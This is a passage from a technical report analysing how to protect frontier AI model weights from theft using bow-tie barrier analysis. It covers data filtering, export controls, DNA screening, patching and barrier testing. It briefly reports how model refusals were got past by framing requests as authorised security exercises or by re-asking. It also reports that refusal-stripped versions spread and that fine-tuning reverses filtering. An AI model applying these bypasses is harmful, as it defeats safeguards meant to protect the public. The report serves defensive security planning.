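Tests on neighbouring subjects don't measure the most obvious drawback of filtering, which is that the model doesn't learn the removed subject. A model that knows no virology is less useful to someone designing a vaccine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that filtering huge datasets is expensive, makes mistakes and can lower the quality of the remaining data. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

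A filter also doesn't stop the model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the summary. Models with circuit breaking resisted even then, which is a good reason to combine the two methods. But combining fine-tuning with a summary defeated every defence the researchers tried.

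They argue that this weakness may matter little in practice, because a person who can find the right document for the model can also read it without the model. That is fair when the document directly answers a simple question, but less convincing for a frontier model, which could combine dozens of papers and explain them to a beginner. They couldn't test this because their models were small and had no training in following instructions.

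O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer can also use the weakness to its advantage by keeping sensitive knowledge in a separate database, which the model may consult only when it works for trusted users. A thief who took the weights would then have to steal the database too, or find the same information elsewhere.

### What it would cost to undo a filter

Searches found no published test of filtering at frontier scale. Several frontier developers say they filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none gave precise details of what it had removed or how it had checked the result. Anthropic's description of the training data for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions filtering but doesn't name any subject that was removed. Even with this filtering, the company judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known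 chemical or biological weapon.

The model in the running example is about 145 times as large as those in *Deep Ignorance*. The compute needed for each token rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so each token would take roughly 145 times as much compute.

| Assumption | Computing cost of the attack |
|---|---|
| 305 million tokens are enough at any size | About $7,000 |
| The number of tokens also grows in proportion to the model | About $1 million |

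Both figures would be lower for a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, as many large models do. The evidence is mixed on whether larger models need more tokens. Glarou and Jaggi's attack on document filtering needed slightly fewer tokens as the models grew, while the protein models needed more.

Suitable text may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. The biology collection that O'Brien and colleagues used for their attack came from a project that cost more than $200,000, though that sum also covered other subjects and the tests. They estimate that high-quality text for a real attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. Dangerous material would probably be harder to get than the harmless substitute they used.

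A lone professional in RAND's class OC2, with $10,000, could barely afford the cheaper attack and could not afford the text. A criminal group at OC3, with $1 million, could afford the text and perhaps the training, but it would need people who can train very large models and a biologist to judge the answers. A state operation at OC4, with $10 million, can pay for either version. If the state has a weapons programme, it probably also has the documents that the filter removed and scientists who need the model less. The analyst should therefore give the filter a separate failure probability for each class of thief, with a value close to 1 for states.

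Publishing the weights weakens the barrier further, because one skilled person can restore the missing knowledge and post the new version for others to use without training the model themselves. The filter protects against unskilled users only until someone does this. Abliterated models, which have had their refusals removed, already spread this way, although removing refusals is much easier than teaching a missing subject. A restored model still provides only information, so an attacker also has to get past obstacles such as the screening of DNA orders.

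### Biology and cyber skill

Filtering works best on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training data. Specialised biology is an example, because few web pages explain how to modify a particular virus and a model is unlikely to work out the details from unrelated text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works less well on general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests, because these don't depend on particular facts. In earlier research, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick than models that had seen it.

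Cyber skill is harder to filter out because much of it is ordinary programming skill. A model that can find bugs to fix can usually find bugs to exploit. Even if a developer removed texts about known attacks, the model would still learn how software works and fails from billions of lines of code. Removing enough code to prevent this would also ruin the model as a programming assistant. Searches found no published experiment on filtering cyber skill out of a language model, so these claims rest on reasoning rather than measurement.

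Anthropic's products show how closely the two abilities are connected. The company describes the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as an advance in coding and as having the strongest overall cyber abilities of any model it has released. It sells Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to search customers' code for vulnerabilities and suggest repairs. A developer that removed its model's ability to find vulnerabilities would lose a product that defenders want.

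On the diagram, a data filter for biology therefore belongs only on the branch that ends in a biological attack, not on the one that ends in a cyberattack. A developer that calls its model "capability-limited" without naming the limited capability could easily get credit for the limit on both branches.

### Keeping the strongest model inside the company

A developer can also sell a weaker model and keep its best one for its own staff. If the strong model never leaves the company's research machines, a thief who breaks into the public service gets only the weaker model's weights. With Fable 5, by contrast, Anthropic still ran the strong model on the public service and sent only certain requests to a weaker one.

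This reduces the number of places where a theft can start. The benefit belongs on the left of the diagram because it makes theft rarer but does not limit the harm afterwards. If thieves succeed at any one site once in a hundred years on average, a model at twelve sites is stolen about once in eight years, and a model at two sites about once in fifty. This estimate assumes that all sites are equally secure. If the two remaining sites are research clusters where many engineers can open the file, the risk from insiders may hardly fall. Determined thieves will also concentrate on those two sites.

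Another proposal is to confine dangerous knowledge to a removable part of the model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) is a recent example. As Maiwald and colleagues describe the approach, training places the knowledge in a small set of parameters, which the developer can remove before release. One training run then produces two different weight files, a full version for trusted users and a limited one for everyone else.

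The removed part needs better protection than the rest because it is small. In the running example, a part with 2 percent of the parameters would take up 20 gigabytes. At 1 megabit a second, a thief who already had the limited version could copy the missing part in less than two days, compared with 93 days for the whole model. The developer would have to store that part separately, with its own access list and a much lower egress limit.

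## Obstacles to misuse outside the developer's control

A thief with a complete copy of the weights still needs chips to run it. A biological attack also takes materials and laboratory skill, and a cyberattack takes a target with an unpatched flaw. Chip makers, DNA companies, software firms and governments control most of these obstacles. The developer can count them as mitigating barriers but can do little to strengthen them on its own.

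### Chips to run the model

The weights have to fit in the memory of the accelerators that run them. The table shows how many accelerators it takes to hold the 1 terabyte of weights in the running example.

| Accelerator | Memory of each | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 80 gigabytes | 13 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 128 gigabytes | 8 |
| NVIDIA H200 | 141 gigabytes | 8 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 180 gigabytes | 6 |
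| NVIDIA B300 | 288 gigabytes | 4 |

The accelerators also need memory for the text that each user is working on, so a thief would probably use a standard server with eight B200s or B300s. A thief who accepts some loss of quality could use a single B300, which would hold the compressed 144-gigabyte copy from the egress calculation.

Serving many users takes more resources. If the model uses all its parameters for every token, the server has to read the full terabyte of weights from memory to generate each one. A B300 reads about 8 terabytes a second, so eight of them can generate at most 64 tokens a second for a single user. But the server can generate a token for each of many users from the same read. Suppose that, after losses, it serves 100 users at 30 tokens a second each, or 3,000 tokens a second, and that each accelerator rents for $5 an hour.

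| Use of the stolen model | Accelerators | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|
| One server, for up to 100 users or agents | 8 | $960 |
| 5,000 agents working without a break | 400 | $48,000 |
| 10 million users who each receive ten pages a day | About 2,100 | About $250,000 |

The assumed rent and speed give a price of about $0.004 per thousand tokens, close to RAND's upper estimate from 2024. A model that uses only some of its parameters for each token would run faster.

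A lone professional at OC2, with $10,000, could rent one server for ten days. A criminal group at OC3, with $1 million, could rent one for almost three years or run 5,000 agents for three weeks. One server is enough to do damage. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts the cost of one long attempt to break into a simulated company network at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The need for chips therefore hardly hinders a single attack, but it does limit how many attacks a criminal group can run at once.

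A leading state can afford everything in the table, but it may still lack enough chips for AI research, because experiments and training runs can take tens of thousands of them. For a state, computing power is therefore an obstacle mainly on the branch that ends with a stronger model.

### Export controls and cloud checks

The United States restricts exports of advanced accelerators to China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications to export the H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The newer B200 and B300 stayed under the stricter policy. Eight H200s can hold the running example's weights, so a few approved sales would supply enough chips to run a stolen model. China also makes its own accelerators, including the Ascend 910C, and smugglers bring in others. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case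 against a network accused of exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips.

Export controls can't prevent China from running a stolen model, but they can limit how many copies it runs and how much computing capacity it has left for research. This makes them a partial barrier on the research branch and a very weak one on the other branches.

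A thief can also rent accelerators in another country without importing anything. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. Two years later the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which still needed Senate approval. Neither measure was in force in early 2026. American policy on chips changed several times in 2025, so an analyst who relies on either kind of control should check the current rules and write the date on the diagram.

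Even strict identity checks would miss many thieves. A thief can order eight accelerators through a front company, and the order will look like any small software company's. The distillation campaigns against Anthropic used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, so false identities are available in bulk. The cloud company may also be unable to see what a customer runs, because confidential computing hides a thief's model as well as it hides a developer's. Checks are a more serious obstacle to a criminal group that wants 400 accelerators, because large orders are rarer and get more attention from sales staff.

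### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A model can explain how to make a pathogen, but somebody still has to make it. Some routes require synthetic DNA, which most laboratories buy from specialist companies. A company that screens orders uses software to compare the requested sequence with a database of genes from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a close match, an expert decides whether it matters, since harmless organisms share many genes with harmful ones. The company also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason for the order. It can then ship the DNA, ask for more information, refuse the order, or alert the authorities.

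Many of the largest gene synthesis companies screen orders voluntarily as members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. At the start of 2026, none of the three main Western jurisdictions had a general law in force requiring sellers to screen.

| Jurisdiction | Position on screening |
|---|---|
| United States | A 2024 framework told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. A presidential order of May 2025 demanded a replacement within 90 days, and the deadline passed without one. Two senators introduced a bill for mandatory screening in early 2026. |
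| United Kingdom | The government published guidance for sellers and buyers in October 2024. It is voluntary. |
| European Union | The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. The Parliament and the member states have to agree before it becomes law. |

Published tests give very different impressions of how well screening works. In one, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for pieces of a historic pandemic virus with 38 companies, and 36 shipped the pieces. In another, published in *Science* in 2025, a team led by Microsoft scientists used AI tools to redesign known toxins so that screening software might not recognise them. After its makers improved it, the software caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. The team tested only the software and made none of the toxins.

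The test with real orders is better evidence for a bow-tie because it covers the whole barrier, including the staff who decide whether to ship. But it predates some improvements, so its failure rate of 95 percent is probably too high now. Even a low average failure rate wouldn't show that the barrier works, because an attacker can choose the seller. If nine companies in ten screen perfectly and the tenth doesn't screen at all, an attacker who finds the tenth meets no barrier. A refusal protects the public only if the company reports it or the other companies would also refuse, which is the strongest argument for a legal duty that covers every seller.

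Small machines that print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory need their own screening, and an attacker who does not need synthetic DNA avoids screening altogether. Screening probably works best against novices, who are also the most likely to need a model's help.

### Patching software before the thief arrives

A stolen model with strong cyber skills is dangerous largely because it can find and exploit flaws in software. If defenders get the same model first and use it to fix those flaws, the thief will find fewer, even if nobody notices the theft.

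In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive use. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update from late May, reports that Anthropic and these partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. OpenAI's Daybreak programme also gives defenders early access to its frontier models.

Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change both to better models and to better techniques for steering them and filtering their results. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

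Repairs went more slowly in open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 of them, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, examined 1,752 of these. They found that 91 percent were real and 62 percent were as serious as claimed. By the date of the update, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws, and the projects had fixed 75, or 14 percent. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. If somebody had stolen Mythos Preview that week, most of the reported flaws would still have been open to attack.

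Anthropic's explanation is that many reports were recent and that some projects fix flaws without announcing it. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* objects that Anthropic withholds the details and asks readers to trust it. After five months, the security company VulnCheck compared Anthropic's claim of 421 completed fixes with the project's public ledger, whose main list had 82 flaws with one kind of public identifier and 77 with another. Unannounced fixes may account for some of the difference, but an outsider can't confirm this. An analyst should therefore give credit for fixes to the software that likely victims use, not for a programme's headline total.

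A published fix can also help attackers, because it shows where the flaw was. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built working exploits from 8 of them. It also produced 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, for which it had no source code.

By the autumn this no longer required a restricted model. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3, a model whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai had published in August. They gave it only information that was public when each Firefox version came out. It compromised all six versions released between September 17 and October 26 for about $1,000 each, after preparatory research that cost more than $100,000. The attack let a malicious web page read files on a visitor's computer. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about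 the same total spending, but Ament and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe.

The fastest attack took 12 hours, and the time limit was 48. Firefox and Chrome release updates every week. If fixes became public at random times during the week and everyone updated on release day, an attacker who needs 48 hours could exploit about 71 percent of the flaws before users updated, and one who needs 12 hours could exploit about 93 percent. Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep security fixes private until they can ship them.

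Early access to a restricted model can make attacks harder without removing every flaw, especially as programmers keep adding code. Mozilla had the model months in advance and fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox, but the attacks on the newest versions also relied on a separate vulnerability that nobody had published. Mozilla fixed it on October 27, after Ament and colleagues had reported it.

Patching on this scale also wears people out. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical disclosures that people called "Black October" and reports that emergency responders were under strain. Lambert reads the strain as a sign that the system is working, because more people are joining the effort. That may be right over a year or two, but if a theft happened next month, tired responders would be a degradation factor on this barrier.

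### How quickly open models catch up

Defenders have limited time to use their early access, because openly available models eventually reach the same level. AISI calls this lag a preparation time. Glasswing began in April, and Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says that models of similar ability "have now arrived". GLM-5.3 came out about four months after Mythos Preview. The software industry's usual practice is to wait 90 days before publishing a flaw. If defenders find a flaw on day 40 of early access and fix it at the end of that period, the fix comes on day 130, after attackers have a comparable open model. A theft on day 30 would cut the preparation time to a month.

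Estimates of how far the best open models trail the best closed ones vary. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated in May 2026 that the gap in general ability had averaged four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October 2025 estimate of around three months. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put one leading open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

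In July, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in cyber skill, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The shorter figure comes from 70 separate tasks. The longer one comes from simulated networks, which had no active defenders and which AISI considers weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. In the same month, a joint test by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found Moonshot's Kimi K3 well behind the closed frontier. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

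The newest estimates of how far open-weight models lag the frontier on cyber tasks are for GLM-5.3, and they differ. CAISI estimated in September that the model was about four months behind, as reported by Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. A month later, Barry estimated six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The two groups combine different tests, so neither figure is plainly wrong, and four to seven months is a reasonable range for late 2026.

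The added harm of a theft depends on how long the thief can use the model before anyone can download an equally capable one. Suppose the thief takes the running example's weights two months after release and needs another month to set them up. The thief then has a lead of one month if the lag is four months and four months if the lag is seven, so the uncertainty in the lag alone changes the estimate by a factor of four. The lead is longer if the thief takes an unreleased model, because the lag is counted from the release date, and it never ends if the thief steals each new model in turn.

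A short lag before an equally capable open model appears reduces the harm one theft adds, because the same harm would soon be possible without it. Suppose a criminal group with the stolen model has a one-month advantage and carries out two serious attacks in that time, both of which the theft made possible. Once the open model appears, twenty groups each carry out two attacks a month. The theft then adds almost nothing to the total of forty attacks a month, and barriers against theft prevent none of them.

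Tests of GLM-5.3 suggest that safeguards do little to prevent misuse once a model is outside its developer's control. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests the model refused a direct malicious request, but complied 64 percent of the time when the tester described the task as an authorised security exercise. A version with its refusals removed complied every time, and several developers published such versions within days of the release. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the model's developer, and favours restrictions on such models, but others have reported similar results. Ament and colleagues met no refusals when they described their Firefox attacks as a security exercise, and AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

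Defenders can use the same open models, and Ament and colleagues make no claim about which side gains more overall.

Open models' lag in cyber skill is not a reliable guide to their lag in the biological branch. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber tests, and developers may have filtered dangerous biology out of an open model's training data. A stolen model could then keep its advantage in biology long after open models had matched its cyber skill. The lag may also grow. If some developers of open models depend on distillation, as the American agencies allege, blocking it would slow them down and keep stolen weights valuable for longer.

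## Testing whether barriers work and fail independently

Drawing a barrier on the diagram doesn't show that it would stop a thief. *Standardisation of Bow Tie Methodology and Terminology via a CCPS/EI Book* (Manton, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) requires every barrier to be effective, independent and auditable.

An effective barrier is big, strong and fast enough to stop the threat on its own or, on the right-hand side, to greatly reduce the harm. An independent barrier keeps working when the threat arises and when other barriers on the same line fail. An auditable barrier can be checked with tests or records that show whether it works.

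### Five barriers from the diagram

Here are the results for five barriers in the running example. Three of them fail a test.

| Barrier | Effective? | Independent? | Auditable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 1 megabit a second, with an automatic cut-off | Yes, for thefts over the network | Yes, if the thief can't change the settings | Yes: try to send out a dummy file |
| Alarm on a decoy file | **No**: it detects a thief but doesn't stop one | Yes | Yes: open the file |
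| Approval by two people | Yes, against one insider | **No**: an administrator can create the second account | Yes: try to get round it |
| Cloud company's promise that its staff can't copy the weights | Unknown | Unknown | **No**: the contract doesn't allow tests |
| Removal of biology from the training data | Yes, on the biological branch, against thieves who can't retrain the model | Yes | Yes: try to retrain the model |

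The decoy fails because it is only the first part of a barrier. Wolters Kluwer (2022), a software vendor, corrects the same mistake in an industrial bow-tie that listed an alarm and the operator's response to it as separate barriers. The developer could connect the decoy to a program that locks the intruder's account and draw both as one barrier. Even then, the analyst should be cautious because, according to RAND, many experts consider decoys ineffective.

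Approval by two people fails at this developer because an administrator could create an account for a fictitious colleague and use it to give the second approval. An engineer without administrator rights would still need a real colleague's help. The developer can fix this by requiring someone outside the administrators' team to confirm every new account that can approve changes.

The analyst can't estimate a barrier's failure probability from the cloud company's promise that it works, even if the company is telling the truth. The analyst should leave the promise out of the calculation until the developer obtains the right to test the barrier.

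The cap passes only because of its cut-off. For SL4, RAND suggests a hardware limit, such as a low-bandwidth cable, that lets out no more than about 5 percent of the size of the weights in a year, though it says the right threshold needs more research. In the running example, 5 percent is 50 gigabytes, so a thief would need almost three years to send the compressed 144-gigabyte copy. A cap of 1 megabit a second lets out nearly 4 terabytes a year, almost 80 times as much, so at that rate the barrier depends on detecting the thief.

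A barrier's type gives a rough idea of its strength. Manton and colleagues usually expect passive hardware, which works by being there, to be the strongest. Automatic systems come next, then systems that need a person to respond, and finally barriers that rely on people alone. By this ranking, a low-bandwidth cable is better than an automatic cut-off, which is better than an engineer who reads alerts. They also recommend naming one role as the owner responsible for keeping each barrier working.

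### How working barriers decay

A barrier can pass all three tests in January and fail them by June. Four degradation factors are especially likely at an AI developer.

| Degradation factor | What it weakens | Possible degradation control |
|---|---|---|
| Managers grant access exceptions for urgent research | Access list, narrow interface, egress limit | Exceptions expire automatically |
| Researchers forget a copy of the weights on an old server | Every barrier that protects only the known copies | Software searches the network for copies |
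| A team starts using a vendor that nobody has reviewed | Control of suppliers | The vendor gets no account until the security team has approved it |
| Coding agents run with an engineer's full permissions | Access list, approval by two people | Each agent has its own account with narrow permissions |

Even brief exceptions can make a barrier ineffective. Suppose the developer raises its cap to 1 gigabit a second for six hours a month so that researchers can move data. The normal cap is in force more than 99 percent of the time, but a thief needs only 2 hours and 13 minutes at the higher speed to send the full terabyte. An intruder who stays for 122 days, the median for espionage in Mandiant's cases, would be present for about four such periods. The analyst should therefore treat the cap as close to useless against a patient intruder.

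Coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, weaken two-person approval. If one engineer's agent proposes a change and a colleague's agent approves it, the log lists two names although no person has read the change. An attacker who can influence what an agent reads may also be able to misuse its permissions without stealing a password. The rule should therefore require two people to read the change themselves before approving it.

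Some barriers degrade by accident. CCPS and the Energy Institute describe an automatic shut-off on a storage tank that can fail because nobody inspects it, or because a technician sets it up wrongly after maintenance. Similarly, an engineer can forget to restore an egress limit. RAND recommends that developers at SL3 keep a protected reference copy of all software that matters to the security of the weights and frequently compare it with what is running. A mismatch may indicate an intruder or a mistake, and the developer needs to know about either.

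The diagram should show a barrier's current condition separately from its strength as designed. CCPS and the Energy Institute suggest green for a barrier that works as intended, yellow for one that works less well than intended, red for one that is missing or unavailable, and white for one with no data. They advise against numerical scores because scoring takes a lot of work and people are tempted to game it. They also warn that a "real-time" display shows only what was true at the last update. If the egress limit was last tested in March, a green box in October shows its condition seven months earlier.

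### RAND's independent layers

RAND asks for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The number rises because stronger attackers have more unreported software flaws and other unexpected methods to use, any of which might defeat a layer that looked secure.

Appendix B of RAND's report defines layers as independent if each should stay secure even after an attacker has completely defeated all the others. Reviewers test each layer separately and treat the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system's security. A developer at SL4 therefore can't excuse a broken layer by pointing out that three others would have stopped the thief.

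Taken literally, the definition still misses failures that have a shared cause. Suppose two locked doors, one behind the other, open with the same key. If a thief breaks down the first door, the second stays locked, so each door survives the other's failure. But a thief who steals the key gets through both. Similarly, two security layers can hold up when tested separately but fail together if an attacker controls something they share.

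Eight layers is also more than the handful of barriers that usually meet strict criteria on one line of a bow-tie. The counts aren't directly comparable, because RAND counts layers across a whole system and doesn't name them in its lists. But a developer that claims eight layers should be able to name them and say what they have in common.

### Building a dependency table

A dependency table lists the barriers in its rows and the things they might share in its columns. For each cell, the analyst asks whether an attacker who controlled the item in the column could get past the barrier. Each column should name a specific item. For example, "firmware" (the built-in software that starts a device and controls its hardware) is too broad if the servers and the network equipment run different firmware.

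In the running example, suppose the gateway servers that enforce the egress limit are the same make as the servers that hold the weights, and the badge readers use the same identity system as the computers.

| Barrier | Identity system | Administrators | Server firmware | AI chip supplier | Monitoring software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow interface | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Approval by two people | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
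| Confidential computing | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Egress limit with cut-off | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Guards and badge readers | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Removal of biology from the training data | No | No | No | No | No |

Confidential computing depends on the identity system because an attacker who can impersonate the right people can get a harmful program signed. It also depends on the server firmware because some current products rely on the server's main processor for part of their protection.

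A thief has to pass only the barriers on one line of the bow-tie, so the analyst should check the columns separately for each line. No column has a "yes" for every barrier, but some have a "yes" for every barrier on a single line. A state that breaks in remotely faces the narrow interface, confidential computing and the egress limit. All three depend on the server firmware, so one flaw there could defeat the whole line. An insider who sends the weights over the network faces the narrow interface, approval by two people and the egress limit, and all three depend on the administrators. The guards don't help against this insider because nothing is carried out through the door.

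The developer can also use the table to find repairs. If the developer moves the egress limit to a separate device, made by another supplier and run by a different team, neither the server firmware nor the original administrators can defeat every barrier on those lines. This change may be cheaper than adding a new barrier, and it is probably more effective.

*Barrier Diagram (bow tie) Quality Issues for Operating Managers* warns that management and safety culture can create dependencies between barriers that analysts normally consider independent. Before a major release, for example, one impatient manager might extend an access exception, skip a vendor review and postpone a test in the same week. The analyst can add a column for management and check which barriers would still work after such decisions.

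### The formula for a common cause

The dependency table shows where a common-cause failure could happen, and a short formula shows how much it matters. Let *g* be the probability of a shared compromise that defeats every barrier on a line. Let *q* be the product of the barriers' separate failure probabilities when there is no shared compromise. Either the shared compromise happens and everything fails, or it doesn't and the barriers fail together with probability *q*. The joint failure probability is therefore

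*g* + (1 − *g*)*q*.

The result never falls below *g*, however small *q* becomes. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, proves that this formula gives an upper limit for layers of safety filters around an AI model. The paper excludes the theft of weights, but the mathematics applies to any set of barriers. The formula gives an upper limit because a shared compromise might leave some barriers working.

Suppose that each barrier fails one time in ten and that *g* is 2 percent.

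| What the analyst knows | Three barriers all fail | Five barriers all fail |
|---|---|---|
| They are fully independent | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| A shared compromise defeats all of them | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Nothing about how they depend on one another | Up to 10% | Up to 10% |

The last row follows from the fact that all the barriers can't fail more often than any one of them does. In the middle row, two extra barriers achieve almost nothing. If the developer instead keeps three barriers but makes one of them immune to the shared compromise, the joint failure probability falls to

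0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.003,

or 0.3 percent, about a seventh of what it was. Eslamimehr draws a similar lesson. If *g* is higher than the failure probability the developer is aiming for, improving the individual barriers can't reach the target, and the developer has to reduce *g* itself.

Barriers can also be linked more loosely, so that they tend to fail together without a single cause. For two barriers with failure probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a correlation of *ρ* between their failures, Eslamimehr gives the joint probability as

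*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two barriers each fail one time in ten and their failures have a correlation of 0.3, they fail together 3.7 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent if they were independent.

The analyst has to avoid counting the shared cause twice. If a barrier failed some of its tests because the testers had an administrator's password, those failures count toward *g* and should not also raise the barrier's separate failure probability.

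### Evidence from tests

Expert opinion is a poor substitute for testing. RAND's experts agreed more about which measures belong at each security level than about which ones do most to protect the weights. The three tests need different kinds of evidence.

| Test | Useful evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | A staged theft gets no dummy file out | The supplier says the product is secure |
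| Independent | Testers defeat one barrier, or take over something shared, and the next barrier still holds | The diagram shows separate boxes |
| Auditable | An outsider repeats the test and gets the same result | A policy says the barrier exists |

Penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in, are the most familiar source of evidence. RAND requires an outside review at SL2 and continuous testing at SL3. SL3 also requires a highly skilled outside team with enough money for complicated attacks and access to the system's design and code. The team receives an employee's credentials to test the insider line, because a test that starts with only the company's public address provides little evidence about insiders. It can also ask for any other access that would help it test other parts of the system. For SL4, the team should also have a record of dealing with foreign intelligence services.

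Staged theft attempts start inside the protected area, where the penetration test might have ended. RAND describes two kinds for SL4. In one, software in that area continually tries to copy itself and contact a server on the internet. In the other, people start from the machine that holds the weights and look for unusual ways to get data out. In 2026, test environments meant to be isolated failed at leading developers, so isolation needs this checking as much as any other barrier. The developer should use a dummy file the same size as the weights, so that a successful test doesn't become a real theft.

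An analyst who gives a barrier a 1 percent failure probability after it passes a single test is mostly guessing, because supporting a figure that low takes many tests. If a barrier stops all of 30 independent attempts, its true failure probability could still be almost 10 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that it is below 1 percent takes about 300 independent attempts without a failure. Automated tests can make 300 attempts in a day, but repeating the same attack shows only that one route is closed. Tests by people cover more routes but are too expensive to run hundreds of times.

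Outside auditors can check whether the tests took place, which machines the tests covered and whether anyone fixed the problems found. Audits are most useful when the auditor can choose the machines, because the developer may otherwise offer its best ones.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders rarely see developers' test results, but they can read the safety frameworks in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria, many based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores date from December 2025. The "risk treatment" category covers security against theft, safeguards against misuse, and other measures.

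| Developer | Overall score | Risk treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% |
| Meta | 21% | 20% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% |
| Cohere (lowest overall) | 8% | 12% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 21% |

A framework that combined the best practices of all twelve would score 54 percent, so most developers could improve a great deal by copying their competitors. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. A developer with no internal auditor has nobody independent to notice when a barrier in its bow-tie has weakened.

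These ratings can't show whether any barrier works. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies promise in their documents, and they acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it writes down. They give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without the report on test results that it had promised in its framework. They also measured whether a framework describes a process, without judging how well the process is designed. Rankings change with the method. Another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5 percent. The ratings are also becoming outdated, since in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy they cover.

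The law gives the documents some force. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A promise to "consider" outside testing "as appropriate" would be hard to break, so the threat of a fine could also encourage developers to write vaguer promises. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice have to give their frameworks to the EU AI Office.

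An outsider who wants to judge a barrier should ask the developer when the barrier was last tested, which places the test covered, who carried it out, and whether the testers started with inside access. A developer can answer these questions without revealing how its defences work.

### When to review the diagram

CCPS and the Energy Institute recommend regular review meetings that cover all known serious problems and examine a few barriers in depth, so that every barrier is examined within, for example, 12 months. Participants consider whether the threats have changed, what condition the barriers are in, whether it is safe to continue, whether anything needs strengthening immediately, and which longer-term repairs come first. For an AI developer, deciding that it isn't safe to continue could mean taking a copy of the weights offline until someone has repaired the faulty barrier.

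Some events shouldn't wait for the next meeting.

| Event | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A new model or checkpoint has a more dangerous ability | The hazard and every consequence line |
| The developer places the weights in a new data centre or with a new cloud company | All threat lines that start there |
| A supplier, firmware version or identity system changes | The dependency table |
| An administrator or someone who can copy the weights leaves | Access lists, keys and approval rights |
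| A manager renews an exception | The barrier that the exception weakens |
| A barrier fails a test, or the test is overdue | That barrier and any others that share its foundations |
| Another company reports an attack through software the developer also uses | Supplier controls and stored credentials |
| Researchers find a better way to compress models | The egress limit |
| An open model matches the developer's model | The added harm from a theft |

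The developer should assign each of these events to whoever will hear about it first. The purchasing department will know about a new supplier, and the research team about a new checkpoint, before the security team does. Unless these teams are told to notify the analyst, the diagram will be out of date until the next scheduled review.

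## Calculating which barriers carry the load

A barrier's load is the rate of theft with that barrier removed, divided by the rate with it in place. A load of 2 means thefts would happen twice as often without the barrier, and a load of 1 means they would happen just as often. Nuclear engineers use the same ratio, which they call risk achievement worth, to decide which parts of a reactor need the closest attention.

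### The left-hand side in numbers

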